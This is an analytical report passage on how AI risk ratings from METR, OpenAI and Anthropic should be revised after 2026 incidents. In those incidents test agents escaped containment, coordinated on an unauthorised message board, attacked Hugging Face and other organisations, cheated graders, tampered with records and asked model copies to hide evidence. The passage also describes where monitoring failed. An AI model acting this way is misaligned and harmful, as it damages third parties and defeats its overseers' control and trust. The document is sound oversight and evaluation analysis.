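Publishing the steps might also help an attacker, especially if they show which safeguard is weakest. Participants suggested sharing the general structure widely and giving the sensitive details only to trusted bodies. An outside evaluator could then hold the full revision table and confirm after an incident that the company had followed it. Outsiders should probably help choose the triggers too, since a company could otherwise list only events it is confident will never happen.

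No list will cover every incident, so the assessor also needs a rule for incidents the list leaves out. Ana could promise that if agents cause serious harm in a way she hadn't considered, she will raise her estimate of the chance that her breakout rate is wrong from 10% to at least 50% until someone has investigated. That would put the annual risk of catastrophe at no less than about 1 in 200, and the company would know before the incident that it might have to operate with a risk estimate that high.

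## What assessors said about OpenAI's models before July 2026, and what the attack showed

Without a table like Ana's, readers have to work out which earlier claims an incident bears on. METR and OpenAI made several claims about OpenAI's models in the weeks before the July attack, and the attack bears on them in different ways.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had been communicating without permission and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI called that count accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, as Forlini reported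 in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated and traced the attack to its own agents. It admitted responsibility on 21 July. According to California's complaint, however, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, seen limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited, as Booth wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

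### METR's May report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

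The July attack fits METR's definition only loosely. OpenAI's staff had launched the agents, so the agents were running with permission. But nobody had permitted them to work together or to leave the test, and nobody at OpenAI noticed that they had left until 19 July.

If METR was right that agents could already start small rogue deployments in March, the chance of an attack like this at one of the four companies by July might have been 1 in 5. The chance might have been 1 in 20 if METR was wrong, because agents would then have had to gain the ability within four months. With these guesses, someone who was 70% sure of METR's claim in May should have been about 90% sure after the attack. Other guesses would give other figures, but it is hard to think of reasonable ones that would make the attack evidence against the claim.

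METR deserves less credit for this than it would if it had given a number, because "plausibly" would also have been consistent with a year without any rogue deployment.

The attack is much weaker evidence about robustness. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert, and in the cases METR examined, agents that tampered with their records were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. The attack therefore doesn't show how long the agents could have lasted if they had tried to hide from OpenAI's staff. Agents did regain internet access within days of OpenAI's repairs in early July, but only because OpenAI had restarted the tests.

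METR's May report assessed whole companies and their most capable internal models, so an attack driven by an unreleased model was the kind of event it addressed. METR's June evaluation and OpenAI's system card covered the GPT-5.6 models.

### The "reassuring sign"

On 26 June METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which focused on what the model could do rather than whether it was inclined to misbehave. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and the cheating spoiled the measurements. METR estimates the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure.

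OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company. In some, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR nevertheless saw "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". OpenAI had detected and reported these faults, so METR thought the company would also detect worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking. METR thought well of OpenAI's practices because the company monitored its internal deployments extensively, shared information about incidents, and did not train its models against their written reasoning. Such training might have taught the models to hide their intentions.

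Twelve days later, agents in OpenAI's test reached the internet, and OpenAI did not notice for another 11 days. Anyone reading the agents' reasoning could have seen what they intended to do. Some had written that their actions were probably unauthorised.

OpenAI said its monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but were not running on these tests. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models being evaluated ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. OpenAI also ran its agents with fewer safeguards in these tests. METR may therefore have been right about internal deployments but drawn too broad a conclusion from them.

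Suppose a serious case of misbehaviour at OpenAI had a 10% chance of reaching another company before OpenAI caught it if METR's claim was right, and a 50% chance if it was wrong. One case did reach another company, so a reader who had been 70% sure of the claim should now be about 32% sure.

If OpenAI missed agents that wrote down their intentions, that is a reason to doubt that it would catch agents that conceal them, which are harder to detect. This holds even if, as METR's defenders could reply, METR was talking about catastrophic misalignment and cheating on a test is less serious.

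Some evidence supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI's monitors work where OpenAI uses them. OpenAI reported that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used lessons from the attack to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the result probably overstates how well the system works. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new weaknesses.

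METR warned that its June evaluation, like any ordinary pre-release test, could not show whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to OpenAI's systems. It also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said it had changed no conclusion because of OpenAI's review. But a company with this power has more reason to block a worrying conclusion than a reassuring one, so a reassuring one deserves slightly less weight.

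### Attacks on hardened targets

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July, the day after its agents reached the internet. In it, OpenAI wrote that in testing, Sol and a cheaper model called Terra were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets", a claim it had also made in the preview version. A hardened target is one with strong security, but OpenAI did not say in the card how strong.

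The main evidence came from a test in which Sol looked for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers, but never turned one into a complete attack on its own. OpenAI cautioned that tests like this give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

The attack is weak evidence about whether this claim was true. The unreleased research model, not Sol, was the main driver of the attack. According to OpenAI, Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data into a public dataset, which is much less than carrying out an attack from start to finish. Because the research model led it, the attack was about as likely whether or not Sol could have carried one out alone, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

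The card described models that OpenAI was about to release, but the company was already testing another model of comparable size that was more dangerous. An estimate for the whole company would have had to include that model. Many readers of the card probably concluded, wrongly, that OpenAI had no model capable of such an attack, though OpenAI had not said so.

Several safety experts said the attack appeared to show that OpenAI's models had reached the company's own "Critical" level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI had pledged to pause model development at that level until it had worked out better controls.

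A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". The July agents went further in one respect, because nobody had given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. But a model can reach the lower "High" level, which OpenAI had assigned to Sol, by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The attack's level therefore depends partly on whether Hugging Face was hardened or only reasonably hardened. OpenAI could have avoided this argument by naming example targets in advance.

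It is also unclear how a threshold written for a model applies to hundreds of agents working together. METR found that the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. A company that tests agents separately will miss what they can do together. Yet the agents organised themselves, so it seems fair to count the result as something the model can do. The critics have a good case that the research model was at the Critical level, but a poor case that Sol was.

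Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework and that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. This doesn't settle the argument about the July models, because OpenAI treated Astra's abilities as a separate reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models after the attack, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

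### Low rates and many agents

OpenAI also reported in the card that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended, "though absolute rates remain low". To compare them, it took records of coding work inside the company, had each model continue from the same point, and graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covered actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring, and level 4 covered actions that were part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI had not observed Sol taking any level 4 actions, a statement that would be hard to repeat after July because some Sol agents had joined the attack.

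The July agents worked in very different conditions. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and had given them a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI later found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during this test if it had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

A difference of that size means that misbehaviour can be very rare in ordinary use and almost certain in a large test. Suppose an agent starts something serious in one run in a million with the normal safeguards, and in one run in 10,000 without them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. If there were 30,000 and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would start something serious was

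$$1-(1-0.0001)^{30000}\approx 0.95$$

The attack is therefore almost no evidence against a low rate in ordinary use.

The agents did not act independently, however. METR looked at 533 agents active on their shared message board as the attack sped up, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. To predict this, OpenAI would have needed to estimate both how often an agent misbehaves when it works alone and how many others would follow one that misbehaved.

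OpenAI cannot attribute everything to the difference in conditions, because it wrote in the card that these rates were most useful as a signal about the risks of using the model inside the company, and the July test took place there. The card also included what now looks like a precursor. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Sol an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. OpenAI disclosed this but did not estimate how often such behaviour would lead to something worse.

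Outsiders can't fully compare the conditions because, as Forlini pointed out, OpenAI's August report left out the agents' instructions. METR had noted in June that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Warnings from late May onwards

Around 26 May a team at OpenAI saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and gain internet access it should not have had. The leaders who later dealt with security incidents did not know what this meant. On 26 June, the day METR published its reassurance, agents in another test gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. An alert the next day led staff to the test and the agents' message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down. Staff took away the agents' access, and the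 tests resumed on 7 July.

METR's June judgement may still have been reasonable given what METR knew. If OpenAI had told METR about the late-May observation, METR should have been less reassured. If OpenAI had not, its incident sharing, which METR praised, was less complete than METR believed. OpenAI has less excuse for its own claims. A company that publishes a risk estimate should make sure the people writing it hear about such incidents.

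The agent really had reached the internet, so the late-May observation was not a false alarm. If signs like these come before every serious escape, but also before one in ten tests that end harmlessly, someone who had put the chance of a serious escape at 2% should have raised it to about 17% on seeing them. An attack would still have been unlikely, but the risk would have justified watching the next test closely.

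OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It had tested the isolated environment, but the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. It had not extended the safeguards on its products to all its internal tests. It had not expected agents to be so persistent with tasks they could not solve, or so willing to accept goals from one another. It wrote in a blog post that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". Only the first wording is an admission of a mistake, which may matter to the lawyers in the California suit.

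OpenAI now requires monitoring for any test in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. It also expects staff to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had been in place in June, the people who wanted the test to continue would have had to justify continuing it.

### Ability, inclination and containment

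For the attack to happen, OpenAI's models had to be able to carry it out, they had to try, and OpenAI's containment had to fail. How foreseeable the attack was depends on all three.

*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which the research organisation Epoch AI published the day after OpenAI's admission, argues that the models' hacking ability was foreseeable. Earlier tests had led experts to expect that leading models with disabled safeguards could carry out this kind of attack, though the details would have been hard to predict. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. The security company Irregular had reported that Sol found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices.

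Epoch AI wrote with hindsight, which could have affected its choice of test results but not the results themselves. OpenAI's system card contains others that are less alarming. Sol completed the Institute's 32-step simulated attack in seven of ten attempts, but the Institute warned that real company networks are larger and more complex. Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges in Irregular's new test, and none of the nine hardest. These results are consistent with both OpenAI's claim and Epoch AI's, because a model that usually fails against the best-defended targets may still succeed against some real companies.

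Epoch AI treated whether the models would choose to attack as a separate and very important question, and gave no probability for it, so its argument leaves open whether anyone should have expected an attack. Someone who was 90% sure in June that OpenAI's models had the ability might have given only a 1% chance that they would use it against a real company during a test. That person would have been right about the ability but still put the chance of an attack at only 0.9%.

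METR and the UK AI Security Institute had both caught Sol cheating before the attack became public, so there was evidence that the model would break rules to pass a test. It was much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate, which partly explains why the attack surprised Ajeya Cotra of METR.

OpenAI's staff may have been less surprised. One told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* says media reports suggest that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. This account is second-hand, but if it is true, someone had foreseen that the models might be inclined to carry out such an attack, as well as able to.

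Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, made the harshest criticism of the containment. She told Booth that isolated software environments are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never truly sealed because the agents could use it to download software. She contrasted it with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. An outside reviewer could have made the same criticism on 7 July, without hindsight.

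Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain this one. His worry is reasonable, but the attack is limited evidence for it, because OpenAI had left its monitors off and restarted the tests soon after a break-in. A more careful company might have contained the same model. Still, the attack shows that an assessor should not assume containment will work just because the developer has tested it.

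### No probability to check

METR's June evaluation, METR's summary of its May report, and OpenAI's system card give no probability for an attack of this kind. OpenAI did publish numerical forecasts in the card, but for things such as how often Sol would break content rules.

Nobody can therefore use the attack to score these assessors, or say exactly how much less to trust them. The attack supports METR's May claim and counts against its June one, but the 90% and 32% above depend on guesses that METR never made. If METR had published its own figures, its critics could have judged it by them.

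OpenAI had a good opportunity to make such a forecast on 7 July, when it restarted the tests. Someone could have written down the chances that an agent would reach the internet, that one would attack another organisation, and that staff would notice within a day. Agents had already reached the internet in May, so a very low figure for that would have been hard to defend. An attack on another organisation had less precedent, although OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May. One forecast would have shown little about the forecaster's accuracy, but OpenAI runs many tests and could soon have scored many forecasts.

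The public could check such forecasts only if developers reported what happened. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it risks causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Booth. OpenAI was not legally required to disclose its part in this one. Hugging Face would have announced the attack anyway, but if the agents had escaped without harming another company, the public might never have heard. A developer that publishes a forecast should therefore promise at the same time to publish the result.

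## Anthropic's change of rating from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment four times in ten months, so readers can compare what it wrote before and after an incident. It published the fourth rating about two weeks after disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

### Four ratings in ten months

| Published | Models covered | Rating |
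|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Models in use on 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

The October rating, published in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Most of the evidence dated from before 20 August 2025, about two months before the report came out. Anthropic also meant the rating to apply to future models within certain limits, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

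In February, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. It argued that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals and was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence about it. By April, Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, earlier versions hide what they were doing. It concluded that the risk had risen but was still "very low", and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

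The wording therefore stayed the same in April, when Anthropic thought the risk had risen, and changed in August. Readers can't tell which rise was larger. If "very low" means anything below 1 in 10,000, a ninefold rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 11,000 would not change the rating, but a further rise of about a fifth, to 1 in 9,000, would change it.

The risk being rated also changed. The relevant section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers "sabotage", while the August edition's covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The August definition of misalignment, which Zvi sets out, can apply to a model that does nothing visibly wrong. It counts a model as misaligned if the model's internal processing could affect what it does and a reasonable person who fully understood that processing would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

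The models were also more capable. Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the advance was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which had not been enough to change the rating. Anthropic attributed the rise in August to incidents, though a stronger model or a new definition could have accounted for some of it.

### The incidents Anthropic found in July

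On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case dated from April.

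In each test, Claude had to find a piece of secret information, called a flag, on a simulated network. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Each time, it recognised that the company's systems were real and continued the attack. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

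Mythos 5 went the furthest. It registered an account with a disposable email address and uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had noted that uploading the software would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026.

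In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation and apparently believed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company also told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from that claim.

The rating excludes honest mistakes. If that explanation was right and Claude sincerely believed it was attacking a simulation, the incidents mostly fell outside what the rating covers and gave Anthropic little reason to change it. Anthropic nevertheless changed the rating two weeks later.

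### Raising a rating for uncertainty

In the August report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the rise to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had chosen "low" because it was more uncertain overall.

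This can look like a contradiction, but it is what the argument-failure formula recommends. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in 100,000, there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1 in 100. The total is

$$0.99\times0.00001+0.01\times0.01\approx0.00011$$

or about 1 in 9,000. If an incident raises the chance of a flaw to 5%, the total becomes

$$0.95\times0.00001+0.05\times0.01\approx0.00051$$

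or about 1 in 2,000. The argument still gives 1 in 100,000, but the risk is more than four times what it was.

The incidents were new evidence about how far to trust the arguments behind the rating. The Next Web therefore drew a false distinction when it concluded that Anthropic had raised the rating because of uncertainty rather than new evidence.

Anthropic had good reason to raise its rating before it could fully explain the incidents. It had only just found them, and its account relied heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs, so the rating needed to allow for the possibility that Anthropic had misunderstood the incidents.

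Nobody can say what would reverse a rise attributed to general uncertainty. If Anthropic had instead cited less confidence in its monitoring, better monitoring would be a reason to lower the rating again, and critics could check whether the monitoring had improved. Anthropic could keep an allowance for general uncertainty forever or drop it from the next report, and outsiders would have no grounds to object either way.

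Anthropic said that one argument, based on its experiments with deliberately misaligned models, had become weaker. But readers cannot tell how much this contributed to the change from "very low" to "low".

Zvi strongly agreed that there was enough uncertainty to justify "low", and added that Anthropic's own claims ruled out anything lower. One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone poisoning a model's training data, is "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the total includes this risk, "very low" would have been a mistake even without the July incidents.

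### What Anthropic learned in September

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July explanation. It wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness.

The best evidence came from rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents. When researchers changed the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer output without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system.

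The reruns also weakened a piece of evidence in the July account that fitted a pattern of newer models behaving better. Anthropic had noted then that the research model, the newest of the three, was the one that stopped by itself. In most of its reruns that model kept attacking, so the stop reported in July may have been luck.

Anthropic's August allowance for unknown flaws in its arguments was justified, because a month later it found that one of its explanations was wrong. It could then have been more specific, since its September findings bear on at least four of the claims in the August report.

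| September finding | August claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe | Tests of alignment make unknown, severe and widespread misalignment unlikely |
| The models misbehaved in an unusual test, with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution | Expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low |
| Mythos 5's reasoning would have persuaded a new monitoring system that nothing real was at stake | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
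| Mythos 5's statements may not have matched its internal state, though the evidence is weak | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |

None of these findings refutes a claim. The August report calls misalignment "severe" if it could contribute to one of Anthropic's listed routes to catastrophe, and a model that cheats in a hacking exercise may never do that. Anthropic also found no sign that Claude had pursued goals of its own, worked with other agents or concealed its actions. Other safeguards did better than the monitor that reads models' reasoning. The company's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

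Once an incident is traced to a claim, we can calculate its effect on Anthropic's estimate of total risk. Suppose that misalignment limited to certain contexts accounts for half the total risk, and that Anthropic had expected to prevent 90% of the harm from it. If the monitoring results lower that figure to 70%, the unprevented share triples from 10% to 30%, and the total risk doubles. Restoring the monitors to 90% would return the total to its original level.

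The risk from newer models is a separate matter. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so their behavior on the real internet is hard to predict.

On 23 October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analysed another case, which the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed on 4 August. The Institute had given Mythos 5 a similar hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so the incident could not be blamed on a misconfiguration.

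The Institute counted nine runs in 43, or 21%, whereas the six runs Anthropic disclosed in July were about 1 in 23,500 of the runs it had searched. The figures are compatible because Anthropic searched many kinds of test for break-ins, while the Institute counted any unsanctioned action with real effects in one exercise. But a reader who saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate how often Mythos 5 takes such actions in a difficult exercise with an open connection.

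### METR's reviews of the ratings

On 20 October METR published a review of the misalignment section of the August report. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

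Reviewers who work only from a company's own report can find bad inferences in it, but not incidents that the company missed. METR is better placed to find such incidents in its separate investigation of the hacking incidents. Anthropic agreed to give it eight weeks, which the two can extend, and access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI had given METR's investigators six days on its premises.

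METR had reached a similar verdict before. In October 2025 it agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments. In May 2026 it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but found the argument for it inadequate. A reviewer can reasonably accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it only if it has other evidence, and part of METR's other evidence was that nothing terrible had happened.

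### Silence as evidence

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident in the "very low" rating if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR was right to count this as evidence, but how much it should count depends on how likely people were to notice an incident if one had happened.

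Suppose a model is either high-risk, with a 50% chance of causing an incident in its first few weeks, or low-risk, with almost no chance. If people notice a share *d* of all incidents, the likelihood ratio in favour of low risk after a period of silence is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.5\,d}$$

The ratio is 2 if people notice every incident and about 1.11 if they notice only a fifth of them. The table shows how hearing of no incidents changes the estimate of someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was high-risk.

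| Share of incidents noticed | Likelihood ratio for low risk | Chance of high risk after silence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.00 | 11% |
| Half | 1.33 | 16% |
| A fifth | 1.11 | 18% |
| None | 1.00 | 20% |

At a detection rate of one fifth, nearly seven such periods of silence would provide as much reassurance as one period with perfect detection. These ratios also overstate how reassuring silence is, because they assume that low-risk models almost never cause incidents. If such models had a 10% chance of causing one, the ratio with perfect detection would fall from 2 to 1.8.

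The September disclosure included a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real organisations' systems during a test, after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it when Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 in February and METR reviewed that rating in March.

This does not contradict what METR wrote, because METR was referring to public use and the January incident took place in a test. The models in that test also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic's public products have. A break-in during the test is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was breaking into companies while ordinary customers used it.

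The incidents are much better evidence about detection. Anthropic noticed none of the four when they happened. Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure hadn't noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. In public use, far more people might notice something odd, but a company that misses an intrusion during someone else's test would probably also miss one by a customer's agent. If METR had assumed that people would notice nearly every major incident, it should now give less weight to the weeks without a known one. In the example, someone who had assumed perfect detection and now assumes that people notice a fifth of incidents would have to move their estimate back up from 11% to 18%.

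How strongly a lack of reported incidents suggests that none occurred depends on how the organisation searched for them. In a letter published by his office, Rep. Casar of Texas asked Anthropic whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic could not correctly have affirmed this. Its July search had left out a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. It discovered the omission only while gathering records for METR, so METR's investigation improved detection before it had properly begun.

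Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is a useful test of the search. If it caught only half of such incidents, the chance of its catching all four would be

$$0.5^4\approx0.06$$

or about 6%. By the usual 5% standard, this rules out a detection rate below about 47%, so the search was probably much better than chance but may still have missed some cases. The people who designed it also knew what the four incidents looked like, which makes the test easier than finding a new kind. A search that starts with signs of internet access would not find an agent that quietly damaged research inside the company.

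Silence is even weaker evidence when a model might be hiding something. Anthropic's case depends on its claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned and, separately, a 10% chance that it can hide this completely. If it can't hide it, monitoring has a 90% chance of revealing it. After monitors find nothing, the chance of severe misalignment falls from 10% to about 2%:

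$$\frac{0.1\times(0.1+0.9\times0.1)}{0.1\times(0.1+0.9\times0.1)+0.9}\approx0.021$$

More time without incidents can lower the estimate to about 1.1%, but no further, because a model that can hide completely will look the same however long anyone watches. To lower it further, Anthropic needs direct evidence about what the models can hide, such as tests of whether they can reason without writing their reasoning down. Its August report includes such evidence, but Zvi points out that most of it comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to recognise.

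A lack of public reports sometimes deserves more weight. METR agreed in May that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. Many people would have been proud to announce this, so there is a good chance the public would have heard. But a company that had automated its own research might have preferred not to tell its competitors.

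### Corrections that needed no accident

Anthropic and METR also found faults in earlier estimates, including one about biological weapons, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were off for conversations between its models and contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time.

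Anyone who estimated the risk of biological misuse during those 11 months and assumed the filters covered all traffic was wrong about the filters, even if no contractor ever asked a dangerous question. An investigator could have found the fault at any time during that period by checking which traffic the filters covered, much as the coding agent's assessor could have checked its access settings.

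A real fault may still add little to the total risk. Suppose one person in a million would seek help with a biological weapon, and the filters stop 95% of those who try. Among 50,000 contractors, the expected number who get through is 0.05 without filters and 0.0025 with them, a twentyfold difference. But if 100 million other people use the models with the filters on, about five of them get through, so the contractors' lack of filters adds only about 1% to the total.

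For 11 months, Anthropic did not notice that an important safeguard was missing from a large group of conversations. That is a reason to ask what else it had assumed without checking when it assessed the risk. The Next Web also describes a shorter lapse, in which Mythos Preview was available through an access path without blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained that lapse within 90 minutes of learning about it. The quick response is reassuring, but Anthropic had still taken about two weeks to detect the problem.

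The absence of any known biological attack is weak evidence that no one is planning one. Someone planning an attack would try to keep it secret and might need years to carry it out, so a few months without a known attack would be likely even if someone were planning one.

METR based its criticism of Anthropic's February section on automated research on a close reading. The section considered the threat that a model might take over research and development in some field and so lead to a catastrophe. According to METR, Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do this rested mainly on a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff. METR objected to the sample size, how Anthropic framed the questions, and the lack of detail in the possible answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

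Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said that the model could not replace a researcher, as many as 17% of its staff might have thought that it could. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Leaving that answer out raises the 17% to only 18%, but the error suggests that nobody had checked the figures carefully.

A more serious objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Models could greatly speed up AI research while people still did some of the work, and this might be dangerous too. A larger survey about full automation could not have fixed that omission. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports.

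In August Anthropic addressed partial automation by estimating how much AI was speeding up its progress, for which its policy sets a threshold of a doubling. It told the public that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used one of the private report's indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97.

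An estimate this close to a threshold is very weak evidence of which side the true figure is on. If the estimate is 1.97 and errors of about 0.3 in either direction are typical, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 46%. The chance is somewhat lower if, as Anthropic believed, the estimate was probably too high. "Not yet" accurately summarized the central estimate, but the public could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

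On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Models can cross the threshold while the risk is still low because it is meant as an early warning.

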